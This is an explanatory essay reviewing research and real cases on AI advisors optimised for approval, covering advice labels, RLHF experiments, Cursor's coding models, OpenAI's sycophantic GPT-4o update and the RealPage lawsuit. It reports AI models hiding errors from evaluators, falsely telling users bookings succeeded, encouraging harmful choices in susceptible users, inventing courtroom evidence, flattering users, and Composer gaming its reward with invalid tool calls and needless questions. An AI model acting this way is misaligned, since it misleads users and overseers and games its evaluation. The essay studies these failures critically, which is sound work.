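*Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) tested such a label on advice to cheat. In the experiment, 1,817 people rolled a die in private and reported the result, with higher numbers earning more money. Most first read advice to be honest or to lie, written either by a person or by GPT-J, an early open language model. Some were told which had written it, and a control group read no advice. Advice to lie increased dishonesty, while advice to be honest had no effect. Naming the source changed neither result. Because lying could earn them more, people may have wanted an excuse and not cared where it came from.

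Labels on political messages did not help either. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment on more than 1,500 Americans in which the messages shifted views by almost 10 points. Whether the label named an AI or a human expert made no difference, although most people believed the label.

Telling people they are talking to an AI can even make them easier to persuade. In experiments reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they came from a person. Those who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people in pilot studies thought an AI's position was fixed, so the participants may have seen little point in arguing with one.

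### Disclosing the interest

Someone who knows which way an advisor is biased can try to correct for it. The investors using the bank's chatbot knew that the bank's bonus depended on their choice, but this didn't reduce the chatbot's influence. But the researchers hadn't told them which provider earned the bonus, so they could only have become more suspicious of the advice in general, and with so little money at stake, they may not have bothered to.

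The labels in the bookshop did show which products the chatbot was promoting. They lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 points, which wasn't statistically significant. Given the margin of error, the true reduction could be as large as about 12 points, but nearly half of people would still choose a sponsored book. The labelled chatbot also sold more sponsored books than the one that hid its purpose, so a company that has to disclose which products it is promoting could still gain by promoting them hard.

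Warnings may work better when they come at the right moment. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) cites research in which a just-in-time warning made people less likely to comply with a manipulative chatbot.

Other remedies restrict the advisor. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. Models told to promote the theory substantially increased belief in it, but the increase was much smaller when the prompt also required accurate information. An accuracy requirement would have done little in the share-ranking experiment, where the prompt already limited the model to the facts on display.

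Greubel and colleagues propose that a firm shouldn't recommend a product if another offers the same benefits and never leaves the client worse off, unless the firm records a reason specific to that client. This rule would apply to the worse fund, but it can't settle disputes over which of several defensible options to recommend.

### Paying people to think first

*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) changes the decider's incentives instead. It starts from Bansal and colleagues' acceptance threshold. With the earlier costs of 1 for a mistake and 0.5 for working alone, someone who is right 80% of the time on their own accepts advice from an AI that is only 55% confident.

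Holstein and colleagues add a bonus θ for solving a case independently and getting it right. With the earlier symbols, the person now accepts if the AI's confidence is at least

q + (θq − λ)/(1 + β)

A bonus of λ/q, or 0.625 here, raises the threshold to 80%, which is the person's own accuracy. A bonus of 1 raises it to 95%, and the person then rejects advice that is better than their own judgement. The right bonus therefore depends on how hard the case is and how well the person judges it.

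In one experiment, 180 people each had up to five minutes to classify 30 distorted images. The control group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second group earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus 3 more if they had solved the image themselves. A third group earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus 6 more if they had solved the image themselves and the AI's confidence on it was low. The maximum pay was the same for everyone. The bonus limited to low-confidence images reduced overreliance and improved the joint result of person and AI, while the bonus on every image led people to pursue the extra money and answer less accurately.

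The AI in this experiment had no goal of its own. The selective bonus depends on the AI's confidence scores, so an advisor that benefited from having its advice accepted could overstate its confidence to cancel the person's bonus for checking that advice.

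## Training experiments: language models rewarded for approval or persuasion

Training could produce a self-serving advisor without anyone prompting it to be one, because developers often reward language models for answers that people like. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict people's ratings, and training adjusts the language model to give answers with high predicted ratings. A rater who can't tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one rates them equally, so training doesn't favour the correct one. If convincing answers are easier to produce than correct ones, training will favour the convincing ones.

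Citations are a simple example. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that someone must check the citations to tell a sourced answer from one that merely looks sourced, and that developers skip this expensive step when they collect preferences. The physicians using CORA switched to its answer more often when a citation seemed to support it, so a reward for their approval could favour citations that look supportive, whether or not the sources were real.

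### What the evaluator can't see

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what RLHF rewards when the evaluator sees only part of what happened. In their main example, an AI has installed a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA. The evaluator sees only a log. The driver alone is worth 1, and the driver with CUDA is worth 11. If the CUDA installation fails, the total is −4, or −5 if the AI also suppressed the error message. When the log contains nothing about CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the AI stopped after the driver or hid a failure.

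Suppose the installation works half the time, and the evaluator thinks the two explanations for a silent log are equally likely. She then values a silent log at −2, the average of 1 and −5, which is higher than the −4 she gives a visible failure.

| What the AI does after installing the driver | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries to install CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
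| Tries to install CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF learns the values in the last column, so it trains the AI to hide errors. Lang and colleagues use the term "deceptive inflation" for an AI scoring better by making the evaluator overestimate its work. Honest logging would look better to the evaluator only if she were more than 83% sure that a silent log meant a hidden failure.

An evaluator's suspicion can cause a different failure, which Lang and colleagues call overjustification. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten, and the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. The AI should stop after the driver, which is worth 1, but the evaluator would see a silent log and value it at −4.4. Trying the installation and logging the result is worth −2.5 on average, and the evaluator values it correctly. RLHF therefore trains the AI to attempt an installation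 that will probably fail, just to show that it is hiding nothing. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting going over last week's work, leaving no time to plan next steps.

They prove that if RLHF selects a suboptimal policy over an optimal one, the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator and that she doesn't know the AI's policy. If she knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, like the decider in Bayesian persuasion, her ratings would be right on average and the problem would disappear.

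Developers could try to correct for what the evaluator believes when she sees a silent log. Lang and colleagues simulated this in four cases where ordinary RLHF failed, giving the algorithm her exact beliefs. It found the best policy in three, once by luck, but in the case shown in the table, the AI it trained still hid errors. A successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the AI suppressed errors, so the algorithm can't learn from her ratings how differently she values the two.

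### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this problem with real evaluators. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Another model wrote short programs. Evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and could run their own tests.

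The researchers compared each model before and after RLHF. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbots' answers. For the programming task, they rewarded code that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. A false positive here is a wrong output that an evaluator judged to be correct.

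| Task and reward | Rise in approval | False positives before RLHF | False positives after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. With the first reward model, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time after RLHF, which is worse than random guessing. They tried at least as hard as before, using the full three minutes on the reading task and spending slightly longer on the programs. The reading model invented evidence before RLHF too, but afterwards its inventions were more convincing and its arguments contradicted themselves less. One program passed all four of an evaluator's tests, and the evaluator was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the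 full set of tests.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate, while approval rose only slightly or fell. False positives increased much less than with the other rewards. On the reading task, training had not improved the explanations, so evaluators often said they were unsure.

Later work has cast serious doubt on the main results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they corrected the bugs in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. A commenter on a LessWrong post about the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, reports that Wen defended the setup as realistic, but the commenter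 disagrees with him.

The original paper's summary of its training data also gives some reason for doubt, because it lists the question, answers and argument as inputs to the first reward model, but not the passage. If that model never saw the passage, it could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded. The table is therefore better evidence of what a badly flawed reward can do than of what ordinary RLHF does. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

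### Learning which users to mislead

Paid evaluators are usually anonymous to the model, so training can favour only behaviour that works on evaluators in general. Users often reveal things about themselves, so a model can treat different users differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when developers train models on users' ratings, as some companies already do.

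The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the assistant on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, the assistant tried to make a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. Users tended to rate the assistant badly if it mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation gave those who tried it a good experience, which could improve their later ratings, and the assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks.

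In a third setting, users wanted support for harmful desires, such as taking drugs. At first, all of them rewarded encouragement. The researchers then reduced the share who did so to 2%, and the assistant learned to encourage that 2% while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. The researchers had described the susceptible users as gullible or overdependent, but the targeting also emerged when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility. The assistant had learned something like an acceptance model from ratings alone.

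Standard tests can easily miss behaviour aimed at so few people. After training in which 2% of users were susceptible, the model's scores for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) were no different from before. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful advice, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. Another safeguard used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the assistant from falsely claiming success, but the assistant learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by questioning whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

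The researchers decided what their simulated users would reward, so these results don't show how many real users would reward the same things. They argue that a small minority would be enough. They also pointed to Wen and colleagues' study as evidence of similar effects with real people, but that support is now much weaker. (Carroll worked on both the simulations and the critique.)

Harmful behaviour also emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. But the experiments provide little evidence about whether models would seek reliance over a long relationship, because most conversations lasted one or two turns. Attempts to optimize over as many as ten turns made training unstable and didn't produce significantly more harm.

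### Rating advice after its consequences

One possible remedy is to ask for the rating later. Suppose a shopper wants an 8K television, and the assistant knows that none on offer is 8K. If the assistant claims that one is, the shopper may be pleased at first, but not after the television arrives. An evaluator who rates the conversation immediately has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant can influence that prediction.

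In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a form of training in which shoppers rate an assistant's advice after seeing the outcome. Waiting for real purchases would be slow and could harm people, so they used a language model to simulate each purchase, its outcome and the shopper's rating. The simulated outcome depends on what the shopper does, not on what the assistant claimed, so the assistant can't improve it by describing the product falsely, even if the simulator is inaccurate.

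With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the true value of the shoppers' decisions fell. With hindsight ratings, both rose. Llama-3.1-70B simulated the shoppers in training, but Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people. They scored a purchase at −1 if it didn't meet the person's requirement. Otherwise the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product scored 1. Buying nothing scored 0.

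| Result with real people | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People who used the first version would have done better on average by buying nothing. But a company that surveyed users of both versions at the end of the conversation would have seen almost no difference between them.

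Feedback given in hindsight can still miss bad advice. In the study with people, those who bought nothing received no further information, so an assistant that talked someone out of a good purchase would not be corrected, as in the example of products A and B. Shopping is also an easy case, because the buyer soon learns whether the television has 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions with many stages would need more elaborate simulations. For medical advice, the simulator would have to predict what each treatment would do to the patient, and an assistant trained on those predictions would learn any errors in them.

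### Rewarding a change of belief

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model directly for persuading someone. Their courtroom game resembles the example of the prosecutor and the judge, but uses 1,221 real cases from London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. One language model plays the prosecutor and receives a fixed list of evidence, while another plays a juror who can't see the list. After each of the prosecutor's three arguments, the juror reports a probability of guilt.

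Unlike Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, this one could invent evidence, although its instructions told it to be honest. Its reward was

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1·f

Here μ₀ is the juror's initial belief in guilt, μ₃ is the belief after the third argument, and *f* is a score for using the right format. The reward does not depend on whether the defendant was guilty or on whether the argument was true.

The researchers trained two prosecutors, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, for 100 steps on 1,121 cases and tested them on the other 100. The juror was a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which was either neutral, starting with a 50% belief in guilt, or stubborn, starting with 10%. Before training, Qwen3-4B raised the stubborn juror's belief by an average of 49 percentage points, and Qwen3-8B raised it by 37. After training, both raised it by 86 points, to near certainty.

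Much of this persuasion involved invented evidence. Training raised the prosecutors' fabricated claims against the stubborn juror from about one per game to more than six. In one case about a sailor's stolen bag, the trained 4B model cited a surveillance video from a public house, although the trial took place before 1914. Fabrication also increased against the neutral juror, but by a smaller amount. After training, 73% of games with the neutral juror contained at least one fabricated claim, compared with nearly all games with the stubborn one.

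In Pan and colleagues' model, where the advisor can't lie, a stubborn judge gets more informative advice. An advisor that can lie without penalty can meet a demand for stronger evidence by making it up.

The neutral juror was also unusually easy to lie to, because it was told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true and had no way to check. A human juror would hear from the defence and might wonder about the video. The experiment is therefore a good test of what a reward for persuasion encourages when nobody checks the claims, but a poor guide to how often the same lies would work on people.

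### Which tactics paid, and where they spread

Wei and colleagues sorted the prosecutors' tactics into 31 acceptable and 11 misaligned strategies. The misaligned ones include inventing evidence, distorting real evidence, and telling the juror what probability to believe. Training for persuasion increased the number of different misaligned strategies per game by more than 25%.

The researchers analysed 8,800 games, adjusting for the strength of each case, the model and the prompt. The strategies most strongly associated with a higher final belief included distortion, invented evidence and dictating the juror's belief, but also some acceptable ones, such as appeals to logic. A model could have earned a high reward honestly, but the reward did not favour honest methods over dishonest ones.

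After the courtroom training, both models also invented more claims in two games they hadn't trained on, and the 8B model's count more than doubled. In one game, a seller tried to persuade a buyer to view a house. In the other, a nutritionist advised a patient on how to have more energy. Training a model to persuade in one product could therefore affect its honesty in another. The nutrition game is a narrow test, though, because it has only five underlying facts.

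### Did the models know the claims were false?

Wei and colleagues distinguish deception, where a model deliberately lies, from hallucination, where it mistakes a fabricated claim for part of the evidence. To tell the two apart, they collected fabricated claims from the start, middle and end of training. They showed each claim to the models from all three stages and asked whether it was a fact about the case.

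The researchers asked the model about its fabricated claim in two ways. In the direct version, the model was given the case and the evidence but no conversation. In the other, it was given the trial up to just before the fabrication, and the judge then interrupted to ask about the claim and required a truthful answer. If a model calls the claim false when asked but still uses it in court, that suggests deception, whereas calling it true suggests hallucination.

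Training made the models more likely to produce fabrications and worse at recognizing them. Claims from later in training were easier to recognize as false, so the fabrications had become more blatant. But when shown the same claims, later models accepted more of them as true than earlier models did. The models also made more mistakes when answering as the prosecutor than when asked directly.

Wei and colleagues attribute this last difference to hallucination under pressure. It could also be deception, since a prosecutor willing to invent a witness may also be willing to confirm to the judge that the witness exists. This objection applies less to the direct questions, but a model's answer to a separate question is only indirect evidence of how it treated the claim while arguing.

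### What reduced the fabrication

Wei and colleagues added training in recognizing invented evidence, which might help if models invent evidence partly because they can't recognize it. The models became nearly perfect at recognizing it, but they used about as many misaligned strategies as before. They still made claims they could recognize as false when the reward favoured doing so.

Listing the permitted and forbidden strategies in the prompt reduced misaligned tactics at first, as did fine-tuning the models on honest arguments beforehand, but both effects faded as training for persuasion continued. In some games, the model wrote in its reasoning that a tactic was forbidden but still used it in its argument.

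Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 from it for each misaligned strategy another model found in a game. After 200 training steps, the 4B model used 56.7% fewer misaligned strategies and the 8B model 55.3% fewer. Their persuasiveness still rose, but only by about 27% and 26%. The best compromise combined the penalty with instructions and fine-tuning on honest arguments written by GPT-5.4-mini. With all three, misaligned strategies fell by 72.1% and 60.5%, while persuasion improved by 31% and 48.5%.

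The penalty reduced coercive tactics more than distortion and invention. This may be partly because the prosecutor loses 0.3 per game for inventing evidence, whether it makes up one claim or six. A lie also still increases the prosecutor's net reward if it raises the juror's belief by more than 30 points, and the stubborn juror's belief can rise by 90. A penalty for each false claim might work better, but Wei and colleagues didn't test one.

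The same Qwen model played the juror and selected the strategies to penalize, so the prosecutors may partly have learned to avoid what that model detects. The reductions followed a similar pattern when a DeepSeek model replaced Qwen as the juror. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of the AI judge's verdicts in a sample of 30 games, but those games came only from untrained models and models trained with the penalty. None came from the models trained only to persuade, where the counts of fabricated claims matter most.

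### Larger models

The models trained in these experiments were all far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern in a model with 14 billion parameters, but say that larger models still need testing. A more capable model could have less need to invent evidence because it can find better honest arguments. But its inventions would also be harder to catch, because it should avoid anachronisms such as a surveillance video in a Victorian pub.

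Evidence from leading models is less direct. Wei and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 in the courtroom without training them for it, and the best of the small models reached a balance between persuasion and honesty comparable to theirs. They also cite a July 2026 report by Andon Labs, in which Claude Opus 5 ran a simulated vending business as a test and used misaligned tactics on suppliers to get lower prices. Lang and colleagues cite the 2024 system card for o1, in which OpenAI reported that the model sometimes knowingly gave incorrect information or left out important information.

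These cases show that capable models can mislead people without a researcher training them to persuade. They don't show that rewards for approval were the cause, because the companies trained these models with many kinds of data and rewards. To find out, a developer could train two copies of a leading model in the same way, except that the raters see the consequences of the advice for only one of them, and compare how often each copy misleads real users.

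## Deployed systems: products built to have their advice accepted

Companies rarely publish controlled comparisons of the rewards they use in training, so evidence about deployed advisors comes mainly from the companies' own accounts and court cases. Coding assistants are a good place to start because programmers accept or ignore suggestions all day and the software records each choice.

### A reward for accepted code

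Cursor makes a code editor with an AI model, Tab, that predicts the programmer's next change. The programmer can accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company trains the model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor can release a new version and collect enough responses for the next round of training within two hours.

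To illustrate the method, they give the model 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so a model that maximizes it shows suggestions only above that threshold. Developers can set any other threshold *t* by giving 1 − *t* for an acceptance and −*t* for a rejection. They don't have to build a separate model to predict acceptance, though Jackson and colleagues presume that Tab learns something like one internally. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and for jumps to other places in the code.

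The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if the old model showed 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300, the new one would show 790 and they would accept about 303. Rejections would fall from 700 to about 487, so programmers would get about as much help as before with far fewer useless interruptions.

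These figures don't show that anyone's code improved. Accepting a suggestion records what the programmer thought of it at that moment, and a bug that turns up a week later doesn't change the count. The acceptance rate can also rise without any suggestion getting better, because dropping the least promising ones raises the average. To show that the code improved, Cursor would have to compare something like bug counts or the time people took to finish their work.

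### What a filter hides

GitHub's Copilot, another coding assistant, used a separate filter. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Parth Thakkar that Copilot calculated a score from 11 features, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed no suggestion. Jackson and colleagues' best guess is that the score predicted whether the user would accept the suggestion.

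Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, work out when such a threshold saves time. Suppose a programmer takes 5 seconds to check a suggestion, 10 seconds to edit it after accepting it, and 30 seconds to write the code without it. Showing the suggestion then takes 35 − 20p seconds on average, compared with 30 seconds if the assistant stays silent. It saves time only if *p* is above 25%, the same threshold as in Cursor's example. In general, the threshold is

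P* = (checking time + delay) / (writing time after rejection − editing time after acceptance)

The threshold rises to 75% if checking takes 15 seconds and falls to 5% if it takes one second, so nearly all suggestions seem worth showing to a programmer who barely looks at them. The formula includes the time spent checking but not the mistakes that checking catches.

The researchers could not predict these times well, so they relied on predicted acceptance instead. They used two weeks of records from 535 programmers at Microsoft, who saw about 100 suggestions per hour of coding. In the part of the data reserved for testing, one version of their filter would have hidden 52.9% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 91.3% of those.

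Mozannar and colleagues calculate that this filter would have raised the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6%, but say this is probably an overestimate. Their other figures imply a rate of about 38%. Out of every 100 suggestions, the filter would have hidden 53, including nearly 5 of the 22 or 23 that programmers had accepted. The acceptance rate would have risen even though programmers lost a fifth of the suggestions they had used. A milder version, which hid a quarter of all suggestions, would have removed about 6% of the accepted ones.

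Acceptance also depends on what the programmer is doing. In a smaller study by the same researchers, 21 programmers reviewed their sessions and labelled their activity at each point, such as thinking about their code or checking a suggestion. A model predicted acceptance correctly 84% of the time with these labels and 62% without them. A system that could detect these activities could avoid interrupting programmers at bad moments. It could also raise its acceptance rate by showing suggestions when programmers were likely to accept them, regardless of what it suggested.

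### Why short suggestions win

Mozannar and colleagues then tested what would happen if predicted acceptance determined which suggestion was shown. They took correct solutions to 164 Python problems, cut each off at every possible point, and had an acceptance model score the pieces. Ideally, the complete solution would score highest.

When the programmer had already written one to three lines, the highest-scoring piece often came from the start of what remained. For more than 60 of the problems it lay within the first fifth, and for at least 40 it was a single token (a word or part of one). When the model had only a description of the problem, the highest-scoring piece did not tend to be short.

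Cursor's illustrative reward can favor short suggestions. Suppose a programmer would accept a four-line suggestion 40% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.15. The first line alone is more likely to be right, so the programmer might accept it 80% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.55. The assistant can then offer the other lines one at a time and earn more reward, but the programmer has to check and accept four suggestions instead of one. Taking account of a suggestion's size, as Cursor's real reward does, could reduce this incentive.

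Every piece of code in the experiment came from a correct solution, so the lower quality the researchers warn of means less complete code, not more bugs. They also trained the acceptance model only on Copilot's suggestions, which may already have been short, and no programmer saw the pieces. The experiment is better evidence that acceptance is a risky reward than of how much damage it would do in a finished product. GitHub has found that filters of this kind raise the acceptance rate, but Mozannar and colleagues say only a user study could show whether they make programmers more productive.

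### How Composer avoided penalties

Cursor also makes Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's instructions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company turns users' responses into rewards and can release an improved version as often as every five hours. They compared versions in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users. The measure of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These measures are better evidence of quality than a keypress, although a faulty edit can also stay in the code because nobody notices the fault.

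During training, Composer found two ways to avoid a bad score. The first involved tool calls, which it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor had been discarding any example with an invalid tool call, and Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks where it would probably fail. The discarded examples can't have reinforced this behaviour directly. More likely, the penalties for ordinary failures made ordinary attempts less common on these tasks, and invalid calls replaced them because they were never penalised. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

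The second was to ask clarifying questions, which let Composer put off risky edits, since part of its reward depended on the edits it made. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward favoured questions even when they weren't needed. Without a correction, Composer would have made far fewer edits. Cursor noticed the trend through its monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilized the rate of editing.

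The same arithmetic applies to Composer's questions as to Tab's silence. Under the illustrative reward, an edit with a 10% chance of acceptance is worth −0.15 and a question is worth 0, even if the user's instructions are clear. The developers wanted Tab to hold back when it was unsure, but in Composer they had left the model a way to hold back by asking questions, which looked like work.

Cursor describes the broken calls as deliberate, but its finding that training made them more common doesn't settle whether Composer intended to avoid a penalty. Both tricks worked by keeping probable failures out of the evaluation, not by making bad code look good.

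### The case for training on real users

Cursor accepts that training on real users gives a model more opportunities to exploit the reward, but argues that it also makes the exploits easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done, so they object when a trick gets in their way, and the company can then treat each trick as a bug report and use it to improve the training.

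This argument is plausible for coding, where people soon notice that an agent has asked a pointless question or failed to do the work. But it depends on users recognizing the problem, so it is much weaker for subtle security flaws or for agents that tell people what they want to hear. Cursor's own example is mixed evidence for it, since the company says it caught the needless questions by monitoring the rate of edits and doesn't mention complaints.

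Cursor expects agents to work on longer tasks, so users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That should make feedback rarer but more informative, much as shoppers' ratings became more useful once they knew what they had bought. The company is also exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organizations. These versions could learn an organization's coding standards from its programmers' responses, and could equally learn which mistakes those programmers tend to miss.

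### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then widely used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act impulsively.

An advisor can get its advice accepted by agreeing with what the person already plans to do. Such advice doesn't change the decision, but someone who wanted a second opinion hasn't received one and may go ahead with more confidence.

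OpenAI trains its models with several rewards, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

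The update also included changes to the model's memory of users and to the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it on its own. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no results for a version trained without the new reward. The episode is therefore good evidence that a product can become too agreeable after its developers add users' ratings to the reward, but weaker evidence of how much the ratings contributed. The laboratory experiments with simulated users isolate the ratings' effect better, though with much smaller models.

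OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the release. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the pre-release checks tested for sycophancy. OpenAI chose the users' approval over the testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

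OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, it had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

The episode gives Cursor's argument some support, because the problem became clear within two days of the full release. But real users had also tried the model before the release, and OpenAI went ahead because they approved of it. Users' responses can therefore reveal a problem or hide it, depending on what the company measures.

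In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its fuller account, it promised to test for sycophancy and to block a release over concerns about a model's behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. These later promises deal more directly with what went wrong, since long-term satisfaction is still a measure of whether people like the advisor.

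### RealPage: easy to accept, laborious to refuse

RealPage sells software that recommends apartment rents to landlords. The federal government and several states sued it in August 2024, mainly alleging that it helped landlords share confidential data and align their prices. The Department of Justice's amended complaint, *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), also describes how the company allegedly got landlords to accept its recommendations. The details in the next few paragraphs are allegations.

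A property manager usually decides whether to accept the rents that RealPage's software recommends, which she reviews every morning. She can accept many recommendations at once but has to refuse them one at a time. For each refusal, including keeping yesterday's rent, she must write a business reason based on something the software can't take into account, such as nearby construction. Wanting a different price isn't enough. Her explanation goes to a pricing adviser, usually a RealPage employee, who can take a disagreement to her superior.

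In Bansal and colleagues' model of acceptance, this extra work acts like a higher λ, the effort of working out a case without the AI. For someone who is never wrong (β = 1), raising λ from 0.5 to 1 lowers the AI confidence required for acceptance from 75% to 50%. The manager would accept recommendations she would previously have overridden, even though the software is no more accurate.

Written reasons for refusing a recommendation might also reveal an error in the software or stop a careless discount, and the complaint mentions a client who valued the advisers as a check on managers acting emotionally. But a manager who accepts a bad recommendation doesn't have to explain herself, so the procedure catches only mistaken refusals.

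The software can also accept its own recommendations. By default, this auto-accept feature allowed rent changes of up to 3% a day and 8% a week. RealPage allegedly trained its staff to get hesitant landlords to turn the feature on with limits of 0%, so that it changed nothing. Staff then only had to persuade them to widen the limits. An internal training session described "creating enough trust" over time for clients to let the feature accept every recommendation.

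RealPage counts a recommendation as accepted if the final price is within 1% of it. The complaint also gives wider ranges. The first row of the table shows the average acceptance rate for new leases from January 2017 to June 2023.

| Distance from the recommended price | Share of final prices | Range for a $2,000 recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1% | 40–50% | $1,980 to $2,020 |
| Within 2.5% | Nearly 60% | $1,950 to $2,050 |
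| Within 5% | More than 85% | $1,900 to $2,100 |

The government argues that the 1% measure understates RealPage's influence, because a manager may move most of the way towards a recommendation without reaching it, and because accepted recommendations build on one another over time. These objections are reasonable, but the wider ranges overstate the influence. A manager who had never seen the software might often choose a rent within 5% of its recommendation, since both rents would reflect the same building and local market. Measuring the influence would require an estimate of what managers would have charged without the advice.

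### The settlement and the courts

RealPage and the federal government filed a proposed settlement in November 2025. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing, and Fortune (2025) reported that it would pay no damages. Williams reports in *DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Lawsuit With RealPage* that the company denies breaking the law and says it had already made or planned the required changes.

Several terms in the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) deal with acceptance:

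- RealPage may not prohibit, discourage or impede the rejection of a recommended price.
- Users must set their own limits for any auto-accept feature.
- RealPage may not require landlords to accept recommended prices or reward them for doing so.
- It may not give its own staff incentives to get recommendations accepted.

Landlords may still keep records of why their managers rejected a price. The last of these terms is unusual because it goes beyond the screen the decider sees and addresses the incentives of the people behind it.

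Most of the other terms concern data. With limited exceptions, the software may no longer use competitors' confidential data to calculate a recommendation. RealPage may still train its models on that data, but only if it is at least a year old and doesn't come from current leases. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), a monitor will check compliance for three years, with a possible extension of 18 months. The judgment lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four.

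A federal judge in North Carolina has since approved the settlement (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, May 19). That ended the federal government's claims against RealPage without a trial, so no court has ruled on whether the allegations about acceptance are true. North Carolina's attorney general confirmed to WSOC-TV that the state's own case was continuing.

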